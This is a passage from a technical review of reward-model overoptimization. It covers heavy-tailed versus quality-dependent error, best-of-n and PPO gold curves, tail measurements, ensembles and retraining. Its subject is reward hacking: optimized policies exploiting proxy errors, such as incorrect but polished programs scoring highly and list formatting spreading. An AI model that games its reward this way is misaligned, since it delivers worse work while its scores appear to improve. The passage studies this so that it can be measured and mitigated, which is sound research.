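As the threshold t rises, average gold reward falls towards its minimum of zero, roughly as (η/t)^ν. With η = 1 and t = 10, this gives an average of about 0.01 for ν = 2 and 0.001 for ν = 3. A lighter tail (larger ν) therefore makes the outcome worse, whereas with independent error it delays the decline. This happens because the largest errors belong almost entirely to the worst responses. When ν is at least 1, the error is light-tailed at any fixed positive level of quality. The model's overall tail is heavy only because the error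 depends on quality, spreading out more and more as quality approaches zero.

Both results describe the limit of very strong selection, so they don't predict where a gold curve would peak or how it would look at 6 or 10 nats. They also cover only two families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open what happens under dependence when gold reward itself has a heavy tail.

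## Direct measurements of reward and error tails

Gold curves give only indirect evidence about the shape of a reward model's errors. Since 2024, researchers have also examined reward model scores directly, on random text, ordinary responses and answers to problems with known solutions. They have found little sign of heavy tails, but clear evidence that the errors depend on response quality. Calculations without a named source are new and unpublished.

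### Tools for measuring a tail

A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution by plotting each sorted value against the value expected at the same position in the reference. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. If the reference is normal and the sample has a heavier upper tail, the points curve upwards at the right-hand end. An exponential reference is more informative because exponential tails mark the boundary between light and heavy tails. On that plot, the points bend downwards for lighter tails, and their slope increases without limit for heavy tails.

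The Hill estimator measures the tail index ν of a power law. If the tail follows a power law above some threshold c, then log(X/c) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/ν. The estimator therefore averages this logarithm over the k largest values, using the next largest as the threshold:

1/ν ≈ (1/k) Σ log(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i from 1 to k,

where x₍₁₎ is the largest value. For a pure power law, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate when k = 100.

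A single estimate can make a light-tailed distribution look heavy-tailed. For a standard normal distribution, the estimator gives about 0.21 from the top 5% of values and 0.13 from the top 1%, which would suggest a ν of about 5 and 8, respectively. Researchers therefore plot the estimate against k and check whether it settles at a constant, as it does for a power law. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, which is a problem for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary.

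Sample size limits both tools. A pool of N responses provides almost no information about any top fraction of the distribution much smaller than 1/N. A pool of 10,000, for example, has only about a 1% chance of containing a response from the top millionth. But a version of the bound that Gui and colleagues proved for rare errors applies here, so that millionth can change the gold reward of best-of-10,000 by at most 1% of the gold reward's range.

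Within these limits, a large sample can reveal moderately heavy tails. The largest of 16,000 normal values is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. For Student's t, the corresponding figure is about 5.4 when ν = 10 and 4.3 when ν = 30. The departure from normality would be clear on a quantile plot when ν = 10 but might not be when ν = 30.

### Two reward models with mostly light tails

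Kwa and colleagues ran the first such test in 2024. They chose two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. One was an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, built on the language model Pythia, and the other was Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that the chat model Llama 7B-chat had generated, each from five random starting tokens.

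The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's on the model-written text. In the Starling case, the exponential plot bent downwards, the Hill estimate did not stabilize, and the longer tail was made up of low scores, which best-of-n doesn't select.

Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier on the exponential plot could have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. An estimate of 0.20 would imply ν = 5, but normally distributed scores can produce a similar estimate. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the model-written text because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

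They also searched for inputs that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best input found 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats but would raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.026. If scores were normally distributed, exponential tilting could raise the average by about 5 standard deviations at the same divergence. The search therefore found nothing like the policies in their first theorem, but it can't rule them out because it covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

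These measurements are of the proxy reward U, not the error X. The difference hardly matters if the error is independent of quality, because a response of ordinary quality with a very large error would then get a very large score. Heavy-tailed error would therefore make the scores heavy-tailed too.

Looking only at scores could miss large errors that depend on response quality. For example, a reward model makes a large error when it gives an ordinary score to a disastrously bad response. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that scores can have light tails while both error and quality have heavy ones, but consider this unlikely in practice. It would require gold reward V to have a heavy lower tail, which is impossible when V is correctness.

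### Dependence as an explanation for the measured decline

Since light-tailed, independent error can't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves, Kwa and colleagues attributed it to dependence between error and quality. They suggested that a policy optimized for high error may produce features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. They proposed looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, so that exploiting those errors wouldn't reduce quality.

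Kwa and colleagues illustrate dependence between error and gold reward with a proxy that is correct on average at every level of quality. Gold reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so only responses of middling quality can be overrated. As the selection threshold rises, average gold reward climbs to about 0.74 near a threshold of 1.1, then falls to about 0.31 near 3.6. It then recovers slowly towards 1, because among the overrated responses, those with V near 1 need the least error to pass. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly say that it eventually returns to 0. The example still supports their broader point, since an unbiased, light-tailed error produces a substantial decline.

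Kwa and colleagues suggest in a footnote that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed error, and that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models. They tested none of OpenAI's models, so their explanation of Gao and colleagues' curves relies on two quite different reward models.

### Scores of right and wrong answers

Checkable answers let researchers observe the error directly. When V is correctness, a wrong answer has V = 0, so its score is its error, apart from the choice of scale. A right answer's score is its error plus a constant. If error were independent of correctness, the score distributions of right and wrong answers would differ only by a shift.

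Yano and colleagues could check this with a public collection of responses to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. It has 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored every response with six reward models that have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and rank near the top of a 2025 benchmark.

They fitted nine kinds of distribution to the scores of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers to competition mathematics problems, treating right and wrong answers separately. They checked each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. For two Skywork reward models and some of these distributions, the table gives the share of problems on which each distribution passed.

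| Fitted distribution | 1.7B model, right answers | 1.7B model, wrong answers | 8B model, right answers | 8B model, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 23% | 41% | 9% |
| Student's t | 44% | 27% | 42% | 9% |
| Skew-normal | 65% | 43% | 56% | 41% |
| Generalized normal | 60% | 45% | 62% | 28% |
| Laplace | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |

Student's t can fit heavier tails than the normal distribution but passed hardly more often. A skew-normal distribution, which leans to one side but keeps light tails, passed much more often. The generalized normal, which is symmetric and can have heavier or lighter tails than the normal, also did better than Student's t. Since Student's t already allows heavier tails, this suggests that many of the score distributions have lighter tails than a normal one. The scores depart from normality mainly by being lopsided or flat, not through extreme values.

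Although there were 10,000 responses, the published fit statistics imply that a typical fit used only about 300 wrong answers or 180 right ones. The results therefore describe most of each distribution but not the top 0.1%. The fits to right answers may have higher pass rates partly because their samples are smaller, which makes a poor fit harder to detect.

The clearer finding is that reward scores usually vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. Yano and colleagues report average means and variances for six reward models in three settings. Right answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations. Wrong answers had the larger variance in 16, and both exceptions involve the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. On grade-school mathematics, the variance for wrong answers was 1.3 to 3.5 times that for right answers. If the error were independent of whether an answer is right, the two variances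 would be the same, so these differences are direct evidence of dependence.

In 71% of individual cases, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger variance. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually fall as n grew in every one of those cases. Yano and colleagues take this pattern as possible evidence that overoptimization is common in practice. But their accuracy figures suggest that it often begins only at values of n larger than they tested. For four of the reward models, average accuracy across all problems rose with every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%.

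Some of the gaps in variance are tiny, which helps explain the difference. On the Pythia model's answers, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores had a variance of 20 for wrong answers and 19 for right ones, while the means were 4.4 points apart. Yano and colleagues' formula for competing variances implies that the wrong answers would catch up with the right ones only after an impossibly large number of samples.

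The larger variance can also come from very low scores, which never win best-of-n. On grade-school mathematics, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high scores under all six reward models. On the Pythia model's wrong answers to harder problems, the tail of high scores was longer under four of the six. A reward model's risk therefore depends on which language model wrote the answers, and overall variance is only a rough guide to it.

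### Worse than random selection on code

Gui and colleagues tested more directly whether the highest-scoring responses are better than average. They used a public benchmark with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Its five tasks are competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions across many subjects, Python programming, and following instructions with checkable requirements. They evaluated 13 reward models on each task, for a total of 65 combinations.

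For each combination, Gui and colleagues subtracted the average correctness of all 32 responses from the average correctness of the four highest-scoring ones. They call this difference the tail excess. It uses the top 12.5% of scores and is not an estimate of the tail index, which they didn't try to estimate with so few responses per prompt.

The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all in Python programming. In those cases, the highest-scoring programs were less likely to be correct than a randomly chosen one.

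| Reward model | Random right program outscores random wrong one | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

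Four reward models did best at n = 1, where they have no influence on the choice. For Nemotron, InternLM2 7B and Starling, the drop in performance remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These three did worse than random selection at every n above 1, which independent error can't cause. Nemotron is by far the largest of the thirteen models, so size alone didn't prevent the problem.

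Starling is the reward model whose scores Kwa and colleagues found to be approximately normal on model-written text. They tested it on different text, so its scores on programs may be distributed differently. But its apparently light tails on general text did not guarantee that it would choose good programs.

Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise and fall, and its peak came at n = 2. The benchmark stops at n = 32, or 2.5 nats, so we can't tell how many of the other combinations would decline at larger n. Negative tail excess was rare, but the measure doesn't seem to be insensitive to it, because a naive scoring rule based on verbosity had negative tail excess on all five tasks.

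The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus, the tail excess was +13 points on programs by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and −13 points on those by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models, the tail excess also changed sign between language models. High-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often had a docstring and explanatory prose outside the code. These differences suggest that the high scores went to incorrect programs that looked polished and weren't isolated flukes, but they don't establish what caused the high scores.

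In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers with the question shown, as is usual. None of the eight gold curves had a statistically supported decline by n = 256, or 4.5 nats.

Gui and colleagues then gave the reward models only the answers, presented as if a user had written them. For the Tulu reward model, accuracy on the competition problems now peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The answers were the same as before, so the decline came entirely from how the model ranked them. When the researchers restored the usual format but still hid the question, the decline was small and not statistically significant. The missing question therefore can't fully explain the larger decline, and the unusual format may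 have contributed.

### The tail of the scores does not predict harm

Gui and colleagues also tested whether any simple measurement predicts which reward models do harm. They split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations in half, used one half to choose a limit on n, and measured on the other half whether that limit improved correctness. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total. The limit clearly improved correctness in nine tests, eight in programming and one in science questions.

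They compared three predictors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a predictor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low ranking accuracy over all responses | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Wide spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

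The tail excess, which combines scores with correctness, predicted harm very well. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. The failing reward models ranked programs badly at all score levels, so looking specifically at the top scores added little. These failures are therefore poor evidence for errors confined to an extreme tail.

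The spread of the highest scores, without information about correctness, predicted harm no better than chance. Two reward models can have identical score distributions even if one gives its highest scores to right answers and the other to wrong ones. With only nine harmful cases, the test can't exclude a weak relation between spread and harm. The spread of a few scores out of 32 also doesn't measure a tail index. Still, the result is a reason not to diagnose overoptimization from proxy scores alone.

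### Another meaning of "heavy tail"

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses proxy scores alone and reports that some prompts have heavy-tailed rewards. This appears to conflict with the light tails found elsewhere because the paper uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense.

They scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then study the gap between each reward and the maximum. In their model, the share of responses within a gap g of the maximum is g^(1/κ), and they call the tail heavy when κ is large. With κ = 2, 10% of responses come within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with only 0.01% when κ = 0.5. Their "heavy tail" therefore means that many responses score near a fixed upper limit. Under the definition used for reward errors, a bounded reward is light-tailed, because no response can have an extreme score.

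To estimate κ, they apply the Hill formula to the gaps instead of the scores. If r₍₁₎ is the highest reward, then

κ ≈ (1/k) Σ log[(1 − r₍ₖ₊₁₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎)], summed over i from 1 to k.

This can even reverse the conclusion drawn from the usual Hill formula. Suppose a reward model's maximum score is 1,000 and its four highest scores on a prompt are 20, 8, 4 and 2. With k = 3, the Hill formula gives 1/ν of about 1.5, a very heavy tail. After division by 1,000, all four scores are far below the maximum and at almost the same distance from it, so the formula for κ gives about 0.009, which Hsu and colleagues would call a light tail.

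Hsu and colleagues use κ to decide how strongly to favour high scores. When κ is small, good responses are rare under their model, so their method uses weights close to exponential tilting. When κ is large, the method moves towards weights that rise only linearly with the reward. Estimates of κ varied widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. They caution that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and can be wrong when the rewards form several clusters.

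Their experiments went up to n = 1,024 on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. Best-of-n often lost gold reward at large n, while their method mostly kept its gains. This is useful evidence that less aggressive selection can limit overoptimization, but it doesn't show that heavy-tailed error caused the losses, because κ measures how proxy rewards cluster near their maximum and doesn't measure which of them are wrong.

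## Reward-model size, data and ensembles

Gold reward might fall under strong optimization simply because the reward model is weak. In experiments, larger reward models, more comparison data and ensembles (several reward models whose scores are combined) all reduce the decline, but none reliably removes it. How they reduce it is also evidence about the errors. A shortage of data alone should make the gold curve level off rather than fall, and an ensemble can remove only errors that its members don't share. Calculations without a named source are new and unpublished.

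### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy in their main experiment. In their formulas, a larger β makes the gold curve peak earlier and fall faster. β shrank by roughly the same amount each time the proxy doubled in size. Under reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy, so only β differed between the fitted curves.

A small change in β then has a large effect on the peak. If α is 3 times β in the reinforcement-learning formula, cutting β by 10% moves the peak from 55 nats to 106 and raises it by 26%. But at 1 nat, the formula gives a gain of α for every proxy. A better proxy therefore helps much more under heavy optimization than under light optimization.

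If the trend continued, β would reach zero at some finite size and the decline would vanish. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the largest proxy had only half as many parameters as the gold model. Outside this synthetic setting, size clearly isn't enough to prevent the decline, as Gui and colleagues found with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron.

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned very little. Random guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons brought it to 0.684 and didn't change gold reward, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655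 and gave substantially higher gold reward.

They suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. Gold reward at n = 1,000 weakly supported this idea. The five proxies of Coste and colleagues are evidence against it, since they had nearly equal losses but only some of their gold curves turned down.

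For each setting, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on ten amounts of data, from M = 600 to M = 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. This peak rose roughly linearly with √(log M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies under best-of-n, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. When they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them, log M fitted the smallest proxies slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%). Across all ten settings, √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation.

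The data therefore show that the peak grows very slowly, but they hardly distinguish the two logarithmic formulas, which are almost straight-line functions of each other over this range. The theory behind √(log M) treats gold rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and a policy has no reason to expect anything but average quality from the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy is at best choosing the best of about 2pM responses. The gain is therefore at most

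σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only 37%.

Real reward models don't fit this picture closely. Aouad and colleagues tested on new prompts, so none of the test responses had appeared in a comparison, and the proxies had to generalize from features that the theory leaves out. Best-of-n at n = 8,192 also has a KL divergence of only 8 nats, which is a separate limit. In the theory, data would be a tighter limit than this across the whole experiment only if p were below about 0.5%. Aouad and colleagues also used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

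Aouad and colleagues also plot full best-of-n curves for four amounts of data, but they don't report how far gold reward fell after any of the peaks.

### Scarce data alone gives a plateau

One step in their proof bears directly on the decline. Suppose the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparison data T, so that Uᵢ = E[Vᵢ | T] for response i. A policy can use the data and the prompt, but it has no other information about gold reward. If it chooses response i with probability π(i), its expected gold reward given the data is

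Σ π(i) · E[Vᵢ | T] = Σ π(i) · Uᵢ,

which is its expected proxy reward. The two are equal for every policy, however strongly someone has optimized it.

A calibrated proxy of this kind can't make gold reward decline on average. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so the highest achievable proxy reward never falls as the budget grows, and gold reward equals it. Under best-of-n, the highest proxy score among n responses also never falls on average as n grows. With little data, the proxy gives most responses similar scores, and the gold curve levels off early at a low height but doesn't decline with more optimization.

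"On average" here means over all the gold rewards consistent with the data, so a calibrated proxy can still overestimate gold reward in a single experiment. For example, if quality falls off with length faster than the comparisons indicated, gold reward could decline on every prompt at once. But calibrated proxies would underestimate the optimized responses in other experiments by enough to balance this out. The published curves repeatedly show gold reward falling below proxy reward, so the proxies weren't calibrated.

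Some miscalibration is harmless under best-of-n. For example, doubling every score does not change which response wins. A decline requires the proxy to rank the top responses in the wrong order.

Independent heavy-tailed error is one such fault. In the earlier example with power-law error, an answer scoring 100 was less likely to be right than one scoring 4, so a calibrated proxy would rank the first answer lower. Heavy-tailed noise therefore causes a decline only if the reward model does not discount extreme scores.

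The loss trains a reward model to make correct predictions about the pairs in its dataset, but it doesn't pull the scores of unfamiliar responses towards an average. A reward model that has learned a trend from ordinary responses can therefore extend it to responses for which it has no evidence. A lack of data makes this extrapolation possible, but without the extrapolation the curve would plateau rather than decline.

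### What heavy-tailed error predicts for a better proxy

The results on reward-model size and data are not evidence against heavy-tailed error, because better proxies also delayed and reduced the decline in Gui and colleagues' simulations of heavy-tailed error.

How far the peak moves could be more informative. When Gui and colleagues tripled the scale of Student's t error, the best n hardly changed. The tail index mostly determines where the peak lies, while the scale mostly determines its height. The scale also affects how quickly the gain disappears after the peak. Halving it means that losing the same gain takes 2^ν times as many samples, or about 2 more nats for ν = 3.

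If the error is light-tailed but varies more for wrong answers, a slightly smaller difference in spread can push the point where wrong answers catch up about a thousand times further out, according to the formula by Yano and colleagues. If a modest improvement in the proxy moved the peak that far, error with a fixed tail index and a shrinking scale would be a poor explanation. But the tail index could also change as reward models grow, and nobody has measured whether it does.

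### How combining reward models changes the errors

Ensembles allow a sharper test because they separate errors specific to one model from errors shared by all. Suppose the error of model j is C + Eⱼ, where C is the same for every model and the Eⱼ are independent. Averaging the scores of J models divides the variance of the independent part by J but leaves C unchanged. Taking the lowest score or the median also leaves C unchanged.

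If the separate errors have power-law tails, the rule for combining them strongly affects how often extreme errors occur. The average of five errors exceeds a large x mainly when one of them exceeds 5x. For a tail index of ν = 3, averaging therefore makes extreme errors 25 times rarer but leaves the tail index unchanged. The median exceeds x only if at least three of the errors do, and the minimum only if all five do.

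| Rule for combining five models | Large errors needed | Tail index if each model has ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | One | 3 |
| Median | Three | 9 |
| Minimum | Five | 15 |

If the decline comes from heavy-tailed errors that are separate for each reward model in the ensemble, averaging the models' scores should only delay it, whereas taking the median or the minimum should nearly remove it over any range an experiment can reach. If the separate errors are normally distributed, the mean is the best of the three rules. If the models share the errors that cause the decline, none of the rules will help much.

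### Ensembles trained on a gold model's labels

Coste and colleagues combined their five 44-million-parameter proxies by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance between the models from the mean. With clean labels, all three methods raised the final gold reward under best-of-n by about 30% over the average for single proxies, and none overoptimized. When they flipped 25% of the labels, the improvement was about 75%, and only the mean overoptimized.

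Separate heavy-tailed errors would produce this result. Light-tailed errors could too, if the proxies disagreed more about bad responses than about good ones, because the minimum and the variance penalty both lower the score of a response on which proxies disagree. The minimum was also only slightly better than the mean in practice. At n = 12,500 with noisy labels, the minimum beat single proxies on 58.3% of prompts and the mean on 57.8%.

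The PPO runs show more directly that the proxies made different errors. When the policy optimized the mean, the variance between the proxies' scores grew almost threefold during training with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, because the policy was moving towards responses that only some proxies overrated. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. Optimizing the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization under PPO, but neither eliminated it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed with a single proxy, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance.

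Ensembles also helped with larger proxies. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the ensemble mean beat single proxies on 72% of prompts under best-of-n. Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble clearly improved results, and adding a fifth helped little.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They wanted ensembles whose members differed more, so they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five models from different pretraining runs, and a "finetune ensemble" combines five that share their pretraining, as the proxies of Coste and colleagues did. Each reward model's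 zero point is arbitrary, which would make a median or minimum across models meaningless, so they added a small loss term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, but their differences became visible when they were used to select outputs. On Reddit summaries, picking the best of 64 with a 3-billion-parameter model raised that model's own average score by 2.21. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a tenth of the apparent gain was thus specific to one fine-tuning run, and another eighth to one pretraining run. The remaining three quarters combines real improvement with any errors that all the models share.

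Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies at several KL-penalty weights, then scored them with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The table gives the average score on summaries at the best weight and, after the arrow, at the weakest penalty. If there is no arrow, the weakest penalty gave the best score.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
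|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.40 → −1.78 | −0.39 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Larger reward models and more diverse ensembles both reduced the drop. With the smallest reward models, the pretrain ensemble cut it from 1.38 to 0.47. The bottom row shows no decline, but the evaluator may have missed one, because it had learned from the same data as the proxies and probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen the preference data, to judge the policies trained with 3-billion-parameter reward models. By that measure, win rates fell at high KL.

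These experiments don't support the idea that overoptimization comes from heavy-tailed errors that arise separately in each reward model. Such errors should give the median of an ensemble's scores a large advantage over the mean. With the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty, though, the pretrain ensemble scored −0.87 with the median and −0.82 with the mean, and the finetune ensemble scored −1.94 with the median and −1.31 with the mean. Variation between training runs could explain why the median did worse, but it probably wouldn't have hidden a large advantage. Under best-of-64 with the largest reward models, the pretrain ensemble's win rate over the starting model was 90.0% with the mean, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum, compared with 85.3% for single models. The comparison doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors that all the models share, because none of these rules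 would remove them.

Some of the shared errors were easy to identify. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the proportion of answers in list format rose to about 50% for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in this format. They suggest that optimization leads the policy to produce answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models would then give similar scores, so a penalty for disagreement between them would not correct the error.

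Several differences explain why the two groups reached different conclusions. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both produced the labels and judged the results, so any bias in the labels counted as true quality. PaLM 2 was separate from the human labellers, so its judgments could reveal biases that all the reward models had learned from them. Label noise also mattered. Every member of an ensemble saw the same flipped labels, but these follow no pattern that generalizes, so their effect on an unfamiliar response probably depended on the details of each training run, and errors of that sort average out well. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, for 20,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs.

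### Cheaper ensembles and the limits of agreement

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output layers and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. A standard reward model reproduced the rise and fall under PPO, and using three output layers reduced the decline. The ensemble's members share everything except the output layer, so at least some of the error here must have come from how that layer happened to train. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a different kind of combined reward model, reports that ensembles whose members have their own small sets of added weights resist overoptimization better than ensembles that differ only in the output layer. This fits the finding that diversity among ensemble members matters.

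Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of an ensemble's scores alone can detect an error that all its models share. If every model overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if the models were right and the response were better by that amount. Detecting shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality.

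They also estimated how much error real reward models share. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the mean has the same error variance as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. Any noise in that judge's scores enters every model's measured error and looks like an error that they share.

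A second experiment avoided this problem by using grade-school mathematics with checked answers. For each problem, five reward models scored 32 answers from a small language model that was right 3% of the time. Averaging the five scores raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by 2.8 percentage points over single reward models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced how much the scores overstated quality, and this effect was much clearer. The minimum, the variance-based rules and a recent method designed to handle shared errors did not do detectably better than the mean. Averaging led to a right answer on 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one right answer among the 32.

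## Distribution shift and fresh labels

If distribution shift causes gold reward to decline, new labels on the optimized policy's own responses should reduce the decline. Experiments show that they do, but this doesn't show that distribution shift is the cause, because the same labels would also correct rare, extreme errors. Calculations without a named source are new and unpublished.

### Rare responses and new responses

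Best-of-n only selects responses that the base policy has written. Even with n = 60,000, a response that the base policy writes once in a billion attempts wins at most 0.006% of the time. The winners are unusual, but the reward model was probably trained on a few responses like them. It was trained on very few comparisons between two such responses. Among 90,000 random pairs, the number Gao and colleagues used for training, about 1,800 contain one response from the top 1% of the proxy's ranking for its prompt, but only about nine contain two.

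Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the base policy. At 50 nats, a typical response is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy. Such responses are too rare to find by sampling from the base policy, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of this distance may be harmless, for example if the policy has only learned to open every answer with the same polite phrase.

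Whether reward errors are heavy-tailed depends on which responses are measured. Best-of-n selects from the base policy's responses, which researchers can sample, but in reinforcement learning the errors that matter may occur only on responses the base policy never produces. Light tails among the base policy's samples, like those Kwa and colleagues found, can't rule out such errors.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward

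KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with PPO. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it grew roughly as log n under best-of-n and roughly as the square of the number of training steps under unpenalized PPO. The two methods look much more alike at equal proxy reward, although PPO reaches a higher peak.

Gold reward declined even under best-of-n, which only selects from the base policy's samples, so a decline doesn't require responses outside that policy's range. If such responses were the main cause, PPO's gold reward should have peaked lower than best-of-n's, since PPO can produce them. It peaked higher, so moving beyond the base policy's usual output seems to have brought some real improvement along with any new errors.

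Reweighting the base policy's responses would not obviously give PPO this advantage. In the earlier example of a feature that helps at first and then hurts, the peak gain is 1.25 for exponential tilting and 1.41 for best-of-n. At the same average proxy reward, the tilted policy's responses vary more, and more of them overshoot the best value of the feature. PPO may have found good responses that best-of-n would need too many samples to find, or made its responses more uniform, but the published curves don't show which.

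### A larger policy peaks in the same place

If the reward model fails beyond some fixed boundary, such as a certain answer length, a policy that starts closer to the boundary should reach it sooner. Suppose a larger policy in the same example starts with half a standard deviation more of the feature. Under exponential tilting, its gold reward peaks at 2 nats instead of 3.1, and the gain falls from 1.25 to 0.8.

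Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found that the larger policy gained less from optimization but did not peak earlier, with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. They had thought it might peak substantially earlier. One of their hypotheses is that a larger policy only imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, and that optimization then affects it in much the same way.

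This result is evidence against a boundary at the same place for both policies. It is consistent with a form of distribution shift in which problems start at a certain distance from each policy's usual output. But independent heavy-tailed error would also produce it if the error had the same tail index for both policies.

### A formula for repeated retraining

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps. Each round then adds

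(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

and the k rounds together give

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds β·d·log k to the gain from a single round. If α is three times β, the gain from a single round peaks at a divergence of 55 nats, where four rounds would give 2.4 times as much. Each further round adds less, because log k grows more slowly as k increases.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption, which holds if the policy keeps moving in the same direction, on how KL grew in their runs. If each round moved in an unrelated direction, the squared distances would add up instead. They also expected the formula to fail for very short rounds, so k can't grow indefinitely.

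Under this formula, retraining delays the decline but does not prevent it. The peak moves to k times its original distance, or k² times the KL divergence, and becomes k times as high. The formula does not explain why retraining helps, since any cause of the decline that new labels reset in each round would give the same result.

### Gold curves over four rounds

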